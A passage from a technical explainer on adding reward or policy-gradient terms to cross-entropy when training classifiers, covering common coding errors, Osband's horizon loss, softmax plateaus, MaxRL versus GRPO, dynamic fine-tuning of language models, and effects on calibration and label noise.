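The gate also makes the gradient estimate biased, which can do harm. Mei and Osband construct a problem in which one shared parameter sets the probability of an action in two equally likely situations. The action earns 10 in one and loses 100 in the other, so the best policy never takes it. The ordinary policy gradient reaches that policy, but the gated version settles at a probability of about 0.116 because it suppresses the updates from the rare, large loss. They also tested MNIST networks first trained to give one wrong digit for every image. The gated version recovered equally well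 however long this bad training had lasted, while REINFORCE did worse the longer it lasted.

### Five coding errors

Correct code multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by 1 + λp, at least on average. The table shows how five mistakes change this multiplier at λ = 2, for the cat photograph and for a fox photograph that has the same logits and that the network misclassifies as a cat.

| Reward term in the code | Cat, p = 0.665 | Fox, p = 0.090 |
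|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.33 | 1.18 |
| Measured accuracy, as a constant | 1 | 1 |
| Most probable class instead of a sampled one | 3 | 1 |
| True label's log-probability × 1 or 0 | 3 | 1 |
| True label's log-probability × 1 or −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Reward of p, with gradients flowing through it | 1.79 | 0.75 |

**Adding measured accuracy.** Subtracting λ times the batch's accuracy from the loss adds no gradient, because accuracy is computed by comparing the most probable class with the label, and the result has no gradient. When accuracy is the whole loss, the software raises an error. A user who tried this in the fast.ai forum thread *Can I use top_k_accuracy as a loss function?* got an error that the loss "does not require grad". Kiruto, in *Torch.argmax() cause loss.backward() don't work*, got the same error after putting argmax, which picks the most probable class, inside a loss.

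The mixed loss produces no such warning, because cross-entropy supplies a gradient for the sum. With the same random seed, λ = 0 and λ = 100 train identical networks and only the printed loss differs, unless something else, such as an early-stopping rule, uses that value. A reply in *Custom loss function, what's legal in forward pass* gives a quick check. In PyTorch, an output that can pass gradients back has a `grad_fn`, and the output of argmax has none. This check only works on the reward term by itself, before it is added to the cross-entropy.

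**Using the most probable class.** This code resembles REINFORCE, but line 4 picks the most probable class instead of sampling one. The documentation of RLax, a library of reinforcement learning functions, specifies actions sampled from the logits, and the proof of unbiasedness depends on that sampling. Without it, the multiplier is 1 + λ if the top class is correct and 1 if it isn't, so the reward term adds no gradient for examples the network gets wrong. With two classes, an example at p = 0.51 gets the full reward gradient and one at p = 0.49 gets none, whereas correct code treats them almost the same.

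Sampling from the wrong distribution also invalidates the proof, and the notebook with the add-10 exercise does this. It trains a two-class flower classifier with cross-entropy and then with REINFORCE, to compare them. Its sampling function takes a logit, but the code passes it a probability, q, so it samples that class with probability 1/(1 + e^−q), which is always between 0.50 and 0.73. A class the network gives a 1% probability is therefore sampled about half the time. The resulting updates are cross-entropy updates multiplied by a number between 0.27 and 0.73 instead of by p, so REINFORCE looks much more like cross-entropy than it is.

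**Multiplying the true label's log-probability by a 0/1 reward.** Supervised code already computes logp[y], so it is easy to write R × logp[y] where line 7 needs logp[a]. If R comes from a sampled class and there is no baseline, this happens to be correct, because R is 1 only when the sampled class is the label. If R comes from the most probable class, the reward term is zero for every misclassified example, as in the previous case. Multiplying the cross-entropy itself by R, instead of adding a separate term, is worse because the network then trains only on examples it already gets right.

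**Giving errors a reward of −1.** Penalizing mistakes sounds like a fix for the dropped examples. With the true label's log-probability, it does the opposite. On a misclassified example the loss becomes

−log p + λ log p = −(1 − λ) log p.

At λ = 0.5, the example counts half as much as under cross-entropy. At λ = 1, the two terms cancel, and the network learns nothing from the examples it gets wrong. Above 1, the sign reverses, and training lowers the probability of the correct label on those examples. At λ = 2, the fox example contributes log p, which has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling while the classifier gets worse.

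A reward of −1 for wrong answers is harmless in correct code, which applies it to the log-probability of the sampled class. Rewards of 1 and −1 then have an expected value of 2p − 1, whose gradient is twice that of p, so they act like a 0/1 agreement reward with λ doubled. The mistake is to apply the −1 to logp[y], so that the reward term lowers the label's probability when the sampled class is wrong. A baseline can cause the same problem. With b = 0.5, a 0/1 reward becomes an advantage of −0.5 on errors, and code that uses logp[y] reverses its updates on misclassified examples once λ exceeds 2.

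**Letting gradients flow through the reward.** If the reward or the baseline is computed from the network's own outputs and gradients can flow through it, the product rule adds the term −log π(a) ∇R to the gradient of the loss −R log π(a). Since −log π(a) is positive, this term trains the network to reduce the loss by lowering its own reward. A reward computed by comparing two class numbers avoids this problem because it has no gradient.

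Suppose the code uses p as the reward on the true label. If the reward is held constant, the gradient of −p log p is −p ∇log p, which is exactly the policy gradient term. If gradients also flow through the reward, the gradient is −(1 + log p) ∇p, and the update lowers p when p is below about 0.37. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by holding their multiplier constant. In the mixed loss, the total multiplier on the cross-entropy gradient becomes 1 + λp(1 + log p), so the update still raises p until λ reaches about 7.4. Beyond that, it starts to lower p for examples around p = 0.14.

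If the baseline b is not detached from the loss, gradient descent raises it whatever the rewards are, because the derivative of −(R − b) log π(a) with respect to b is log π(a), which is negative. The advantages R − b then drift below zero, even for correct answers.

Libraries prevent both leaks. RLax stops gradients through the advantages by default, and according to its documentation, Texar doesn't pass gradients back through advantages or actions. *Policy Gradient Estimation* computes the reward with gradient tracking off and trains its baseline with a separate loss. However, the exact term −λp must let gradients through p, since blocking them would make the term a constant, and a reward model that trains alongside the classifier needs its own objective.

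## Learning speed: why reward alone lags behind cross-entropy

Reward is an inefficient training signal even without sampling noise. In *Planning to Learn*, Osband trained the same network on ImageNet with cross-entropy and with the exact policy gradient for an agreement reward. Expected accuracy reached 62.1% with cross-entropy but only 4.2% with the policy gradient, although the policy gradient directly optimizes expected accuracy.

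### The ImageNet and MNIST results

Osband trained a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs with AdamW and a constant learning rate of 0.001, changing only the loss between runs. Top-1 accuracy under the policy gradient was 4.3%, so the network had learned very little, and its top predictions were usually wrong rather than just low in confidence.

The choice of learning rate doesn't seem to explain the gap. The policy gradient stayed below 5% expected accuracy at every learning rate Osband tried from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its first gradients are about a thousand times smaller than cross-entropy's, because it multiplies each cross-entropy gradient by the probability of the correct class, which is about 0.001 for an untrained network on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But AdamW already compensates for much of that difference. The comparison may even understate the gap, since cross-entropy did best at the edge of its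 own, narrower range of learning rates and so may not have been fully tuned.

On MNIST, the gap was small. After 10,000 steps, a network with two hidden layers of 50 units had a top-1 accuracy of 97.3% under cross-entropy and 96.4% under the policy gradient. When Osband extended training to 100,000 steps, the policy gradient reached the same accuracy as cross-entropy. The ImageNet runs stopped after 150,000 steps, so it is unclear whether the gap would eventually close there too.

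### Two examples and a limited budget

Osband explains that a gradient measures only the immediate benefit of an update, whereas training consists of many updates, each starting where the last one ended. The table compares two examples, one at p = 0.9 and one at p = 0.01, assuming that raising the logit gap is equally hard for both. It shows how much p rises for each if all the remaining progress goes to it.

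| Remaining progress in the logit gap | Gain for the example at 0.9 | Gain for the example at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| 2.4 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.590 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.958 |

When little training remains, training on the easy example gains more. The gains are equal at about 2.4 units, which would raise the easy example from 0.9 to 0.99 or the hard one from 0.01 to 0.1. With more training left than that, the hard example offers a much larger gain, because the easy one can rise by at most 0.1. The policy gradient weights the easy example at 0.09 and the hard one at 0.0099 however much training remains, so it improves the easy example first even when there is plenty of time for the hard one.

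Osband models this as an allocation problem. The model consists of independent examples, each with its own logit gap, and a fixed total of progress to divide among them, with no network. Each loss divides the progress in proportion to the weights it gives the examples, and the score is the total expected accuracy at the end. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing, which is consistent with the finding that higher learning rates did not fix the policy gradient's slow learning.

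Two small cases show how each loss can waste its budget. In the first, which Osband calls the polishing trap, an easy example has a logit gap of *a*, a hard one has a gap of −2*a*, and the budget is 2*a*. The best plan uses the whole budget on the hard example, raising it to p = 0.5. For *a* = 4, the examples start at p = 0.982 and p = 0.0003. The exact policy gradient raises the easy one to 0.9997 and the hard one only to 0.018, achieving about 7% of the available gain. That share shrinks exponentially as *a* grows.

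Cross-entropy does poorly in the lost-cause trap. Suppose one example is at p = 0.5, another 99 have a logit gap of −10, and the budget is 4. Even the whole budget could not make any of the 99 likely, so it is best to use it all on the first example, which raises that example's probability to 0.982. But the 99 each have a cross-entropy weight close to 1, against at most 0.5 for the first example, which therefore gets no more than 1% of the budget. By Osband's bound, cross-entropy achieves at most about 4% of the available gain. The policy gradient handles this case well because it gives the 99 almost no weight.

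In this model, the two losses behave differently only once some images have a higher p than others. If every image starts at p = 0.001, both losses weight all of them equally. Once some images reach 0.01, the policy gradient gives them ten times the weight of those still at 0.001, while cross-entropy weights them almost the same. An early lead therefore grows under the policy gradient. This plausibly explains the ImageNet failure, but the model doesn't predict a figure as low as 4.2%. It also leaves out the fact that a real network shares parameters between images, so progress on one affects the others.

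### The horizon loss

If the best weighting depends on how much training is left, the loss should change during training. Osband derives such a loss from an identity for cross-entropy, in which σ(z) is the probability that corresponds to a logit gap of z:

CE(z) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − σ(z + s)] ds.

The right-hand side is the total error an example would accumulate if its logit gap rose at a steady rate of one unit at a time, forever. Cross-entropy thus values an example as if training never ended. Stopping the integral at the remaining progress H, and dividing by 1 − e^−H to keep the scale steady, gives the horizon loss:

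L_H = [CE(z) − CE(z + H)] / (1 − e^−H).

This loss weights the logit gap by σ(z + H)(1 − p). The first factor is the probability the example would reach if it received all the remaining training, and the second is the error left on it. When H is very large, the first factor is close to 1 for every example, which gives cross-entropy. When H is zero, it equals p, which gives the exact policy gradient. For the example at p = 0.01, the first factor is 0.97 at H = 8, 0.60 at H = 5 and 0.03 at H = 1, so the loss gradually puts less weight on that example as the remaining training runs out.

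In real training, H isn't known in advance, so Osband estimates it by multiplying the sum of the remaining steps' learning rates by a constant κ. On ResNet-50 with a constant learning rate and κ = 3, H starts at 450 and falls by 0.003 per step, so it is still about 10 when 3,300 of the 150,000 steps remain. The horizon loss is therefore effectively cross-entropy for nearly the whole run.

Osband compared it with the simpler schedule described earlier, which switches from cross-entropy to the exact policy gradient for the last tenth of training. The table gives the ResNet-50 results with a constant learning rate and with cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero.

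| Loss | Constant rate: expected accuracy | Constant rate: top-1 | Cosine decay: expected accuracy | Cosine decay: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.1% | 67.4% | 65.2% | 70.5% |
| Late switch to policy gradient | 65.8% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 71.2% |
| Horizon loss | 67.5% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 71.1% |

With a constant learning rate, the horizon loss raised top-1 accuracy by 2.2 points on ResNet-50, 2.4 on the deeper ResNet-101 and 1.0 on a vision transformer. Cosine decay cut the gain to about 0.6 points on all three networks. Adding weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, left a gain of only 0.2 points on ResNet-50, where cross-entropy alone had reached 73.3%.

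The horizon loss mostly helps when the learning rate is constant, which few people would choose. Cosine decay alone improves cross-entropy training by 3.1 points, more than the horizon loss does at a constant rate. The two may work partly in the same way, because the horizon loss shrinks the weights of hard examples at the end of training and so may reduce the effective step size. Osband acknowledges that the experiments do not separate this effect from that of dividing effort better across examples.

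Under cosine decay, the late switch did slightly better than the horizon loss, and on MNIST the two were about equal. Much of the benefit therefore comes from moving towards the reward late in training, whatever the exact formula. The timing does matter, since no fixed value of H matched the shrinking one on ResNet-50. Values of 10 or more tied with cross-entropy, and values of 3 or less did much worse. Osband shows that the gated estimator from *Delightful Policy Gradient*, without a baseline, corresponds on average to a fixed H of log 2 (about 0.69). The estimator's good results on MNIST may therefore not carry over to ImageNet.

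The tuning is also a problem, because Osband chose κ by its accuracy on the test data, with no separate validation set, and the ten ResNet-50 runs behind the headline figures include the three used to choose it. This favours the horizon loss, though probably not by much at a constant learning rate, where every κ from 0.3 to 100 improved expected accuracy on ResNet-50. At κ = 1, which Osband did not select for ImageNet, top-1 accuracy still rose by 1.5 points on both ResNets but fell by 0.3 on the transformer. Under cosine decay, κ = 1 gave gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points. The improvement looks reliable for ResNets, but it is small under a good training recipe.

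The horizon loss is also suboptimal within Osband's own model. Suppose the budget is enough to learn only one of two equally hard examples. Any rule that sets each example's weight from its own logit gap must weight them equally, which splits the budget. With a budget of 4 and two very hard examples, splitting it achieves only about 24% of the gain from using it all on one.

### Plateaus caused by softmax

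Older work explains why reward training is slow without relying on competition between examples. In *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*, Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019) study expected reward when the reward of every action is known. They point out that once softmax is nearly certain of an answer, right or wrong, expected reward hardly changes with the logits, so training plateaus.

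Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, resembles Osband's. After 250 epochs, a ResNet-20 trained on exact expected reward had a test error of 19.9%, against 10.4% with the usual cross-entropy loss. Expected reward also gave the highest training error of all the losses they tried, so the network was underfitting. In a much longer run, every loss except squared error reached a test error of about 6.5%, so expected reward was only slower, as it was on MNIST.

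In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) work out how long such a plateau lasts. In one of their tests, one action earned more than the others, which all earned the same, as with an agreement reward. Even with exact gradients, the time to escape from a wrong answer was inversely proportional to the initial probability of the right one.

The effect can be calculated for one image by assuming that small gradient steps act directly on the logits and that the wrong classes start out equally likely. With 1,000 classes, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 takes the policy gradient about 128 times as long as cross-entropy. With ten classes, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 takes only about four times as long. This may partly explain why the policy gradient did so much better on MNIST than on ImageNet.

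A companion paper, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), proves that the policy gradient eventually converges to the best possible expected reward when each action has its own logit, with no network producing the logits. If K actions start with equal probabilities and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward after t steps is within 5K²/t of the best possible. For ten actions, this guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 after 10,000 steps, but for 1,000 actions it guarantees nothing until t exceeds five million. The actual shortfall may be smaller than this bound, but the paper also proves that the 1/t rate can't be improved.

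Chen and colleagues show that even with one input and a linear model, expected reward can have a number of local maxima that grows exponentially with the number of actions and input features. Training could then stop at a poor solution rather than just slow down. This can't happen with an agreement reward on a single input. In a linear model, log p is concave and p rises whenever log p does, so neither has inferior local maxima. The theorem matters for rewards that give partial credit, but conflicts between several inputs can create local maxima even with an agreement reward.

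Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, extend both results to logged data, such as records of which product a website recommended and whether the user clicked. They show that the plateaus can last for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. On recommendation datasets with between 60,000 and a million items, they found that how easily an objective could be optimized predicted the final policy's quality better than how accurately it estimated the reward. They recommend a reward-weighted log-likelihood, which is close to cross-entropy. Optimization problems also arise outside neural networks. London, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Off-Policy Learning*, train ensembles of decision trees on expected reward and also derive a substitute objective to get around these problems.

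A plateau and a bad allocation are different failures, although both come from the factor p. A plateau slows learning on an example even when the model trains on nothing else. With an agreement reward, that example's gradient points in the same direction as under cross-entropy, so a larger step would compensate. A bad allocation requires at least two examples and a limited amount of training, and no common change in step size can correct it. Osband used an optimizer that rescales its steps and tried learning rates a hundredfold apart, so a plateau alone is unlikely to explain the 4.2%. In a real network the two failures probably reinforce each other. An image at p = 0.001 has a tiny gradient, and an optimizer that enlarges the whole batch's gradient also enlarges the other images' contributions.

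Cross-entropy has a milder problem when p is close to 1. Mei and colleagues show that, with softmax, it also converges slowly there because its weight of 1 − p approaches zero. They propose replacing softmax with a function that raises each score's absolute value to a power and divides by the sum of the results. Unlike the mixed loss, which changes only how the classifier is trained, this replacement changes the classifier itself.

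### Dividing by the number of successes

A classifier with labels can use cross-entropy. Without labels, a program that receives only a right-or-wrong signal for each sampled answer can't compute cross-entropy, but it can still approximate its gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* does this with a method called MaxRL, which changes one line of REINFORCE. Suppose the program samples N answers to one input and K of them are right. REINFORCE sums the gradients of log π for the right answers and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by K, and makes no update if K is zero.

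For a classifier, it is easy to see what this does. Every right answer is the same class, so each one contributes the same vector, ∇log p. Dividing by K gives exactly that vector, which is the full cross-entropy update, whether one sample was right or fifty. The chance that at least one of N samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the average update is

[1 − (1 − p)^N] ∇log p.

With N = 1 this is p ∇log p, the ordinary policy gradient, and as N grows it approaches the cross-entropy gradient. N samples recover the first N terms of the series for −log p given earlier. More samples therefore bring the objective closer to cross-entropy, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce the noise in the gradient estimate.

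The paper compares MaxRL with GRPO, a widely used method for training language models. Like MaxRL, GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is about √(p(1 − p)) for 0/1 rewards. According to the paper, the weight on ∇p is 1 for expected reward, 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and 1/p for likelihood. Multiplying each weight by p gives the factor by which that method scales the cross-entropy update on average.

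| p | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | MaxRL, 128 samples | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO gives hard prompts more weight than plain expected reward does, but it also enlarges the updates on prompts where the model's probability p of a correct answer is close to 1. Under both methods, the weight of an example at p = 0.99 relative to one at p = 0.01 is 99 times what it would be under cross-entropy. But GRPO puts more of its emphasis on the very easiest prompts. The authors suspect that the rise in weight near p = 1 makes a model's answers less varied, but they leave the question to later work.

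The paper also compares reward with cross-entropy on ImageNet, again with a ResNet-50. REINFORCE with a baseline made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of samples per image, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed cross-entropy. The REINFORCE result, from a separate research group, supports Osband's, since REINFORCE with many samples approximates the exact policy gradient. However, MaxRL needs many samples. At p = 0.001, it takes about 700 per image to bring its average update to half of cross-entropy's.

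One of the paper's language-model experiments fits the argument about training budgets. A model with 360 million parameters was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for up to 50 epochs. GRPO and a standard expected-reward method reached their best accuracy after about 10 epochs. MaxRL was slower at first, overtook them at around 30 and was still improving at the end. A developer limited to 10 epochs would have done better with expected reward, which is consistent with the allocation model.

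### Evidence in favour of reward-only training

The results so far come mostly from networks trained from scratch. Pretrained language models differ because they already give high probabilities to most of the tokens in a typical training answer. Wu and colleagues tested their probability-weighted cross-entropy, called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), on such models. Its update is the exact policy gradient for an agreement reward on each token. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged each model's accuracy over five benchmarks.

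| Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT outperformed cross-entropy on every model and learned faster. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it passed cross-entropy's best final accuracy within the first 10 to 20 steps. This is the reverse of the ImageNet result, although the update has the same form.

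The most likely reason is how strong the model already is on the data before training. The contrast that Li and colleagues found between mathematics data and letter puzzles held more widely, across eight base models and seven domains. Losses that reduce the weight of unlikely tokens work better when the model starts out strong on the data, cross-entropy works better when it starts out weak, and neither is consistently better in between. Strength here has to mean the probability the model assigns to the training tokens, not its benchmark score. LLaMA-3.2-3B solved only about 1% of the problems before training and still did better with DFT, presumably because most words of a written solution are easy to predict even for a model that couldn't have found the solution.

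Another difference is that Osband measured how well a classifier predicts labels, while Wu and colleagues measured how well a model solves problems after imitating solutions. Imitation can make a model worse at this. Cross-entropy lowered the 7B Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. Part of DFT's advantage may be that it preserves more of the pretrained model's ability. Li and colleagues' finding that ignoring unlikely tokens works equally well is consistent with this. The case for weighting by probability is therefore strong when fine-tuning a competent language model, but these results don't show that a classifier learns labels faster from reward.

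*Reinforcement Based Learning on Classification Task Could Yield Better Generalization* (Gupta, 2020) makes a much weaker case. Gupta trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with sampled answers and rewards of 1 and −1, and counted a smaller difference between training and test accuracy as better generalization. The difference mostly stayed below 2 points with reward and above 2 points with cross-entropy. But a network that has learned less from its training data will often have a smaller difference, and after 220 epochs, test accuracy on ordinary images was 52.9% with reward and 59.1% with cross-entropy.

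Gupta's other claim, about robustness, is better supported. Both networks trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. Under a stronger attack at test time, the reward-trained network got 30.4% right and the cross-entropy network 18.0%. Stopping cross-entropy training at epoch 60, when that network was most robust, narrowed the gap. It then scored 26.4% under attack and 51.0% on ordinary images, both slightly below the reward-trained network. Still, this is one small network, and Gupta chose the stopping points using test images. It would take a larger study to show that the reward was responsible.

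### Constant, delayed and rising reward weights

A mixed loss need not learn as slowly as reward alone, because it multiplies each cross-entropy update by 1 + λp, which never falls below 1. On an untrained ImageNet classifier with p = 0.001 and λ = 10, the multiplier is 1.01, so training begins almost exactly as it would under cross-entropy. The reward term gains influence only as p rises, so a constant λ already acts as a warm-up.

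A separate warm-up with cross-entropy should therefore make little difference in a problem with many classes and a moderate λ. It matters more in three situations:

- With only two classes, p starts near 0.5, and λ = 10 multiplies the first updates by about 6.
- With a λ as large as the number of classes, the examples that get ahead first can crowd out the rest. At λ = 1,000, an image at p = 0.001 has a multiplier of 2, and one at p = 0.1 has a multiplier of 101.
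- With sampled rewards, right answers are rare at the start, so the reward term adds mostly noise.

A warm-up is nearly essential if reward replaces cross-entropy entirely. In the DFT experiments, pretraining serves as the warm-up for the language models. *Reinforcing Medical Image Classifier to Improve Generalization on Small Datasets* (2019) started with reward alone, but training was slow, so it added a cross-entropy update with a reduced learning rate to speed it up.

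Once the easy examples have high probabilities, a constant λ shifts effort towards them while there may still be time to learn the hard ones. According to the allocation model, this shift comes too early. The harm is limited when λ is small, since at λ = 1 no example can gain more than a factor of two over another. Other effects may also outweigh it. The PolyLoss experiments in effect tested a constant reward weight, and λ = 2 slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet-21K.

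The allocation model suggests keeping λ near zero for most of training and raising it at the end. Osband's late switch is the extreme version of this schedule and the best evidence for it, but neither it nor the horizon loss tests a gradual rise in λ. Raising λ also enlarges the updates when most learning-rate schedules are shrinking them. Dividing the whole loss by 1 + λ avoids this, and reward then gradually replaces cross-entropy as λ rises. With a finite λ, hard examples still keep some weight. At λ = 10, the multiplier at p = 0.01 is 11% of the multiplier at p = 0.9, compared with about 1% under reward alone.

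Based on Osband's figures, moving towards reward late in training might add about half a point of top-1 accuracy for an engineer who already uses cosine decay, and less with weight decay. Expected accuracy would rise more, by about three points in the ResNet-50 runs, but part of that increase comes only from sharper probabilities.

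## Effects on predicted probabilities and on mislabelled data

The reward term moves a classifier's probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than the labels justify. If a photograph is ambiguous, the classifier becomes overconfident. If it only looks ambiguous because some annotators made mistakes, the extra confidence brings the classifier closer to the truth. The labels alone don't show whether a photograph is ambiguous or mislabelled.

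### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the photographs to which it gives a 70% chance of showing a dog should show one. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a program that reports the overall share of dogs for every photograph is calibrated but doesn't help tell which photographs show dogs. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose average is lowest when the classifier reports the true probabilities for each input. Minimizing one therefore favours both calibration and using the information in the input.

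Let μₖ be the true probability that a given input has label k, and let πₖ be the probability the classifier assigns to that label. With an agreement reward, the expected reward equals the expected accuracy, Σₖ μₖπₖ. This is an average of the μₖ weighted by the πₖ, so it can't exceed the largest μₖ. It reaches that value only if all the weight is on the most likely class (or shared among classes tied for most likely). The classifier can therefore maximize expected accuracy by assigning probability 1 to a most likely class, however uncertain the label is.

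Cross-entropy has a different optimum. The average cross-entropy of the report π exceeds that of the true probabilities μ by

−Σₖ μₖ log(πₖ/μₖ) ≥ −Σₖ μₖ(πₖ/μₖ − 1) = −Σₖ πₖ + Σₖ μₖ = 0.

The first step uses the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. So any report other than the true probabilities does worse than reporting them. If some μₖ are zero, the sums leave those classes out and the result is the same. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule, unlike expected accuracy.

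In the earlier example of ten identical photographs, seven labelled "dog" and three "fox", a classifier that assigns the true probabilities of 70% to "dog" and 30% to "fox" has an expected accuracy of 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Assigning 100% to "dog" raises the expected accuracy to 70% but leaves the top-1 accuracy unchanged.

Squared error, the sum of (πₖ − yₖ)² where yₖ is 1 for the label and 0 for other classes, is also a proper scoring rule. It equals 1 − 2p + Σₖ πₖ², so it combines twice the agreement reward with a penalty that grows as the probabilities become more concentrated. The penalty exactly cancels the reward's incentive to exaggerate. Replacing λJ in the mixed loss with λ(J − ½Σₖ πₖ²) would therefore keep the optimum at the true probabilities. The section on language models discusses rewards for stated confidence further.

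### The optimum of the mixed loss

The mixed loss combines a term whose optimum is the truth with one whose optimum is certainty, so its own optimum lies between them. With two classes it has a simple formula. Suppose an input is positive with true probability μ, and let p be the probability that the classifier reports for "positive", whichever label turns up. The average loss is

L(p) = −μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p) − λ[μp + (1 − μ)(1 − p)].

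Setting the derivative to zero gives

−μ/p + (1 − μ)/(1 − p) − λ(2μ − 1) = 0,

and multiplying by p(1 − p), with d = 2μ − 1, gives

λdp² + (1 − λd)p − μ = 0.

The loss is convex in p, so the root between 0 and 1 is the minimum. For μ = 0.7 and λ = 1, the equation is 0.4p² + 0.6p − 0.7 = 0, which gives p = 0.77. With the same μ and λ = 5, it is 2p² − p − 0.7 = 0, which gives p = 0.89.

| True probability | Reported at λ = 1 | Reported at λ = 5 |
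|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 22.9% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 94.3% | 98.0% |

For rare events, the classifier predicts roughly the true probability divided by 1 + λ. The prediction is accurate when the true probability is exactly 50%, because moving it in either direction doesn't increase the expected reward. It is also accurate at 0% and 100%, so the distortion affects only inputs whose label is uncertain.

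With more classes, the same method gives πₖ = μₖ/(ν − λμₖ), where the constant ν makes the probabilities sum to one. True probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 73%, 18% and 9% at λ = 5. The order of the classes never changes, so the most probable class is still the right one to predict.

### Alarm thresholds and recalibration

Many classifiers do more than output the most likely class. Suppose a screening program raises an alarm when a patient's risk of a disease is high enough, and that missing a case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and the true risk is μ, the expected harm is 9μ without an alarm and 1 − μ with one, so the program should raise an alarm whenever the risk exceeds 10%.

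With λ = 1, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a reported risk of 5.7%, and the program doesn't raise an alarm until the true risk reaches 16.1%, or 28.9% with λ = 5. Top-1 accuracy doesn't reveal this, because it depends only on which side of 50% each patient falls, and expected accuracy improves. The same problem arises at high probabilities. A system that acts without human review above a reported 90% would, with λ = 1, start acting at a true probability of 84%.

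An engineer can repair this distortion in principle. Solving the equation for μ gives

μ = p[1 + λ(1 − p)] / [1 + 2λp(1 − p)],

which turns a report of 5.7% at λ = 1 back into 10%. For several classes, the true probabilities are proportional to πₖ/(1 + λπₖ). Lowering the alarm threshold from 10% to 5.7% would have the same effect as correcting the reports.

A real network only approximates the optimum, so it is safer to fit the correction to held-out data by comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one fitted number. It can't undo this distortion exactly because the size of the distortion depends on the true probability. At λ = 1, the log-odds are 1.43 times their correct value when the true probability is 70%, and 1.28 times when it is 10%. A flexible increasing curve fits better but needs more data.

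Recalibration has other limits:

- A large λ squeezes different risks together. At λ = 5, all true risks from 0% to 10% fall between reports of 0% and 2%, and near zero an error of 0.1 points in the report becomes an error of 0.6 points after correction.
- With reward alone, the optimum is 0% or 100% for every input, and no correction can recover the risks. The horizon loss, which moves towards reward as training runs out, has a partial version of this problem. According to Osband, its optimum can set several unlikely classes to exactly zero, which erases the differences between them.
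- If the reward led the network to neglect some examples, a correction to its outputs won't supply what it failed to learn.
- If the held-out labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, the correction matches the probabilities to the mistakes.

The formula also describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data. Real networks can start out underconfident, as Leng and colleagues concluded for ImageNet-21K. In that case, a positive λ moves the probabilities toward the correct values.

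*Planning to Learn* shows that the horizon loss worsened the predicted probabilities of trained networks. Osband measured log-loss, which is cross-entropy on unseen examples, at a constant learning rate. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the horizon loss raised log-loss from 1.467 to 1.77, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct label fell from 23% to 17%. Top-1 accuracy and expected accuracy, which is the ordinary mean of the same probability, both rose. The geometric mean is very sensitive to small values, so the network probably became more confident on most images, including many that it got wrong. On MNIST, log-loss rose from 0.103 to 0.122. Osband did not measure calibration separately or try to recalibrate the networks, so it is unclear how much of the increase in log-loss a simple correction would remove.

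Osband also applied the planning method to cross-entropy instead of accuracy. This puts extra weight on hard examples for most of training and returns to ordinary cross-entropy at the end. Log-loss fell to 1.364 on ImageNet and 0.089 on MNIST, but expected accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.5 points. With cosine decay, the improvement in log-loss on ImageNet shrank to 0.02.

### Mean absolute error and symmetric cross-entropy

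Researchers who study wrong labels have used the same reward term for years under other names. Mean absolute error, in this literature, adds up the differences between the reported probabilities and the label:

(1 − p) + Σ (probabilities of the other classes) = 2(1 − p).

Minimizing mean absolute error is the same as maximizing expected accuracy. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, remark that the true probabilities minimize mean absolute error. That is correct when the error is measured between the predicted and true probabilities, but training measures it against individual labels. If p is the probability the classifier gives to the observed label, the average of 2(1 − p) for a given input is lowest when the classifier puts all its probability on the most common label.

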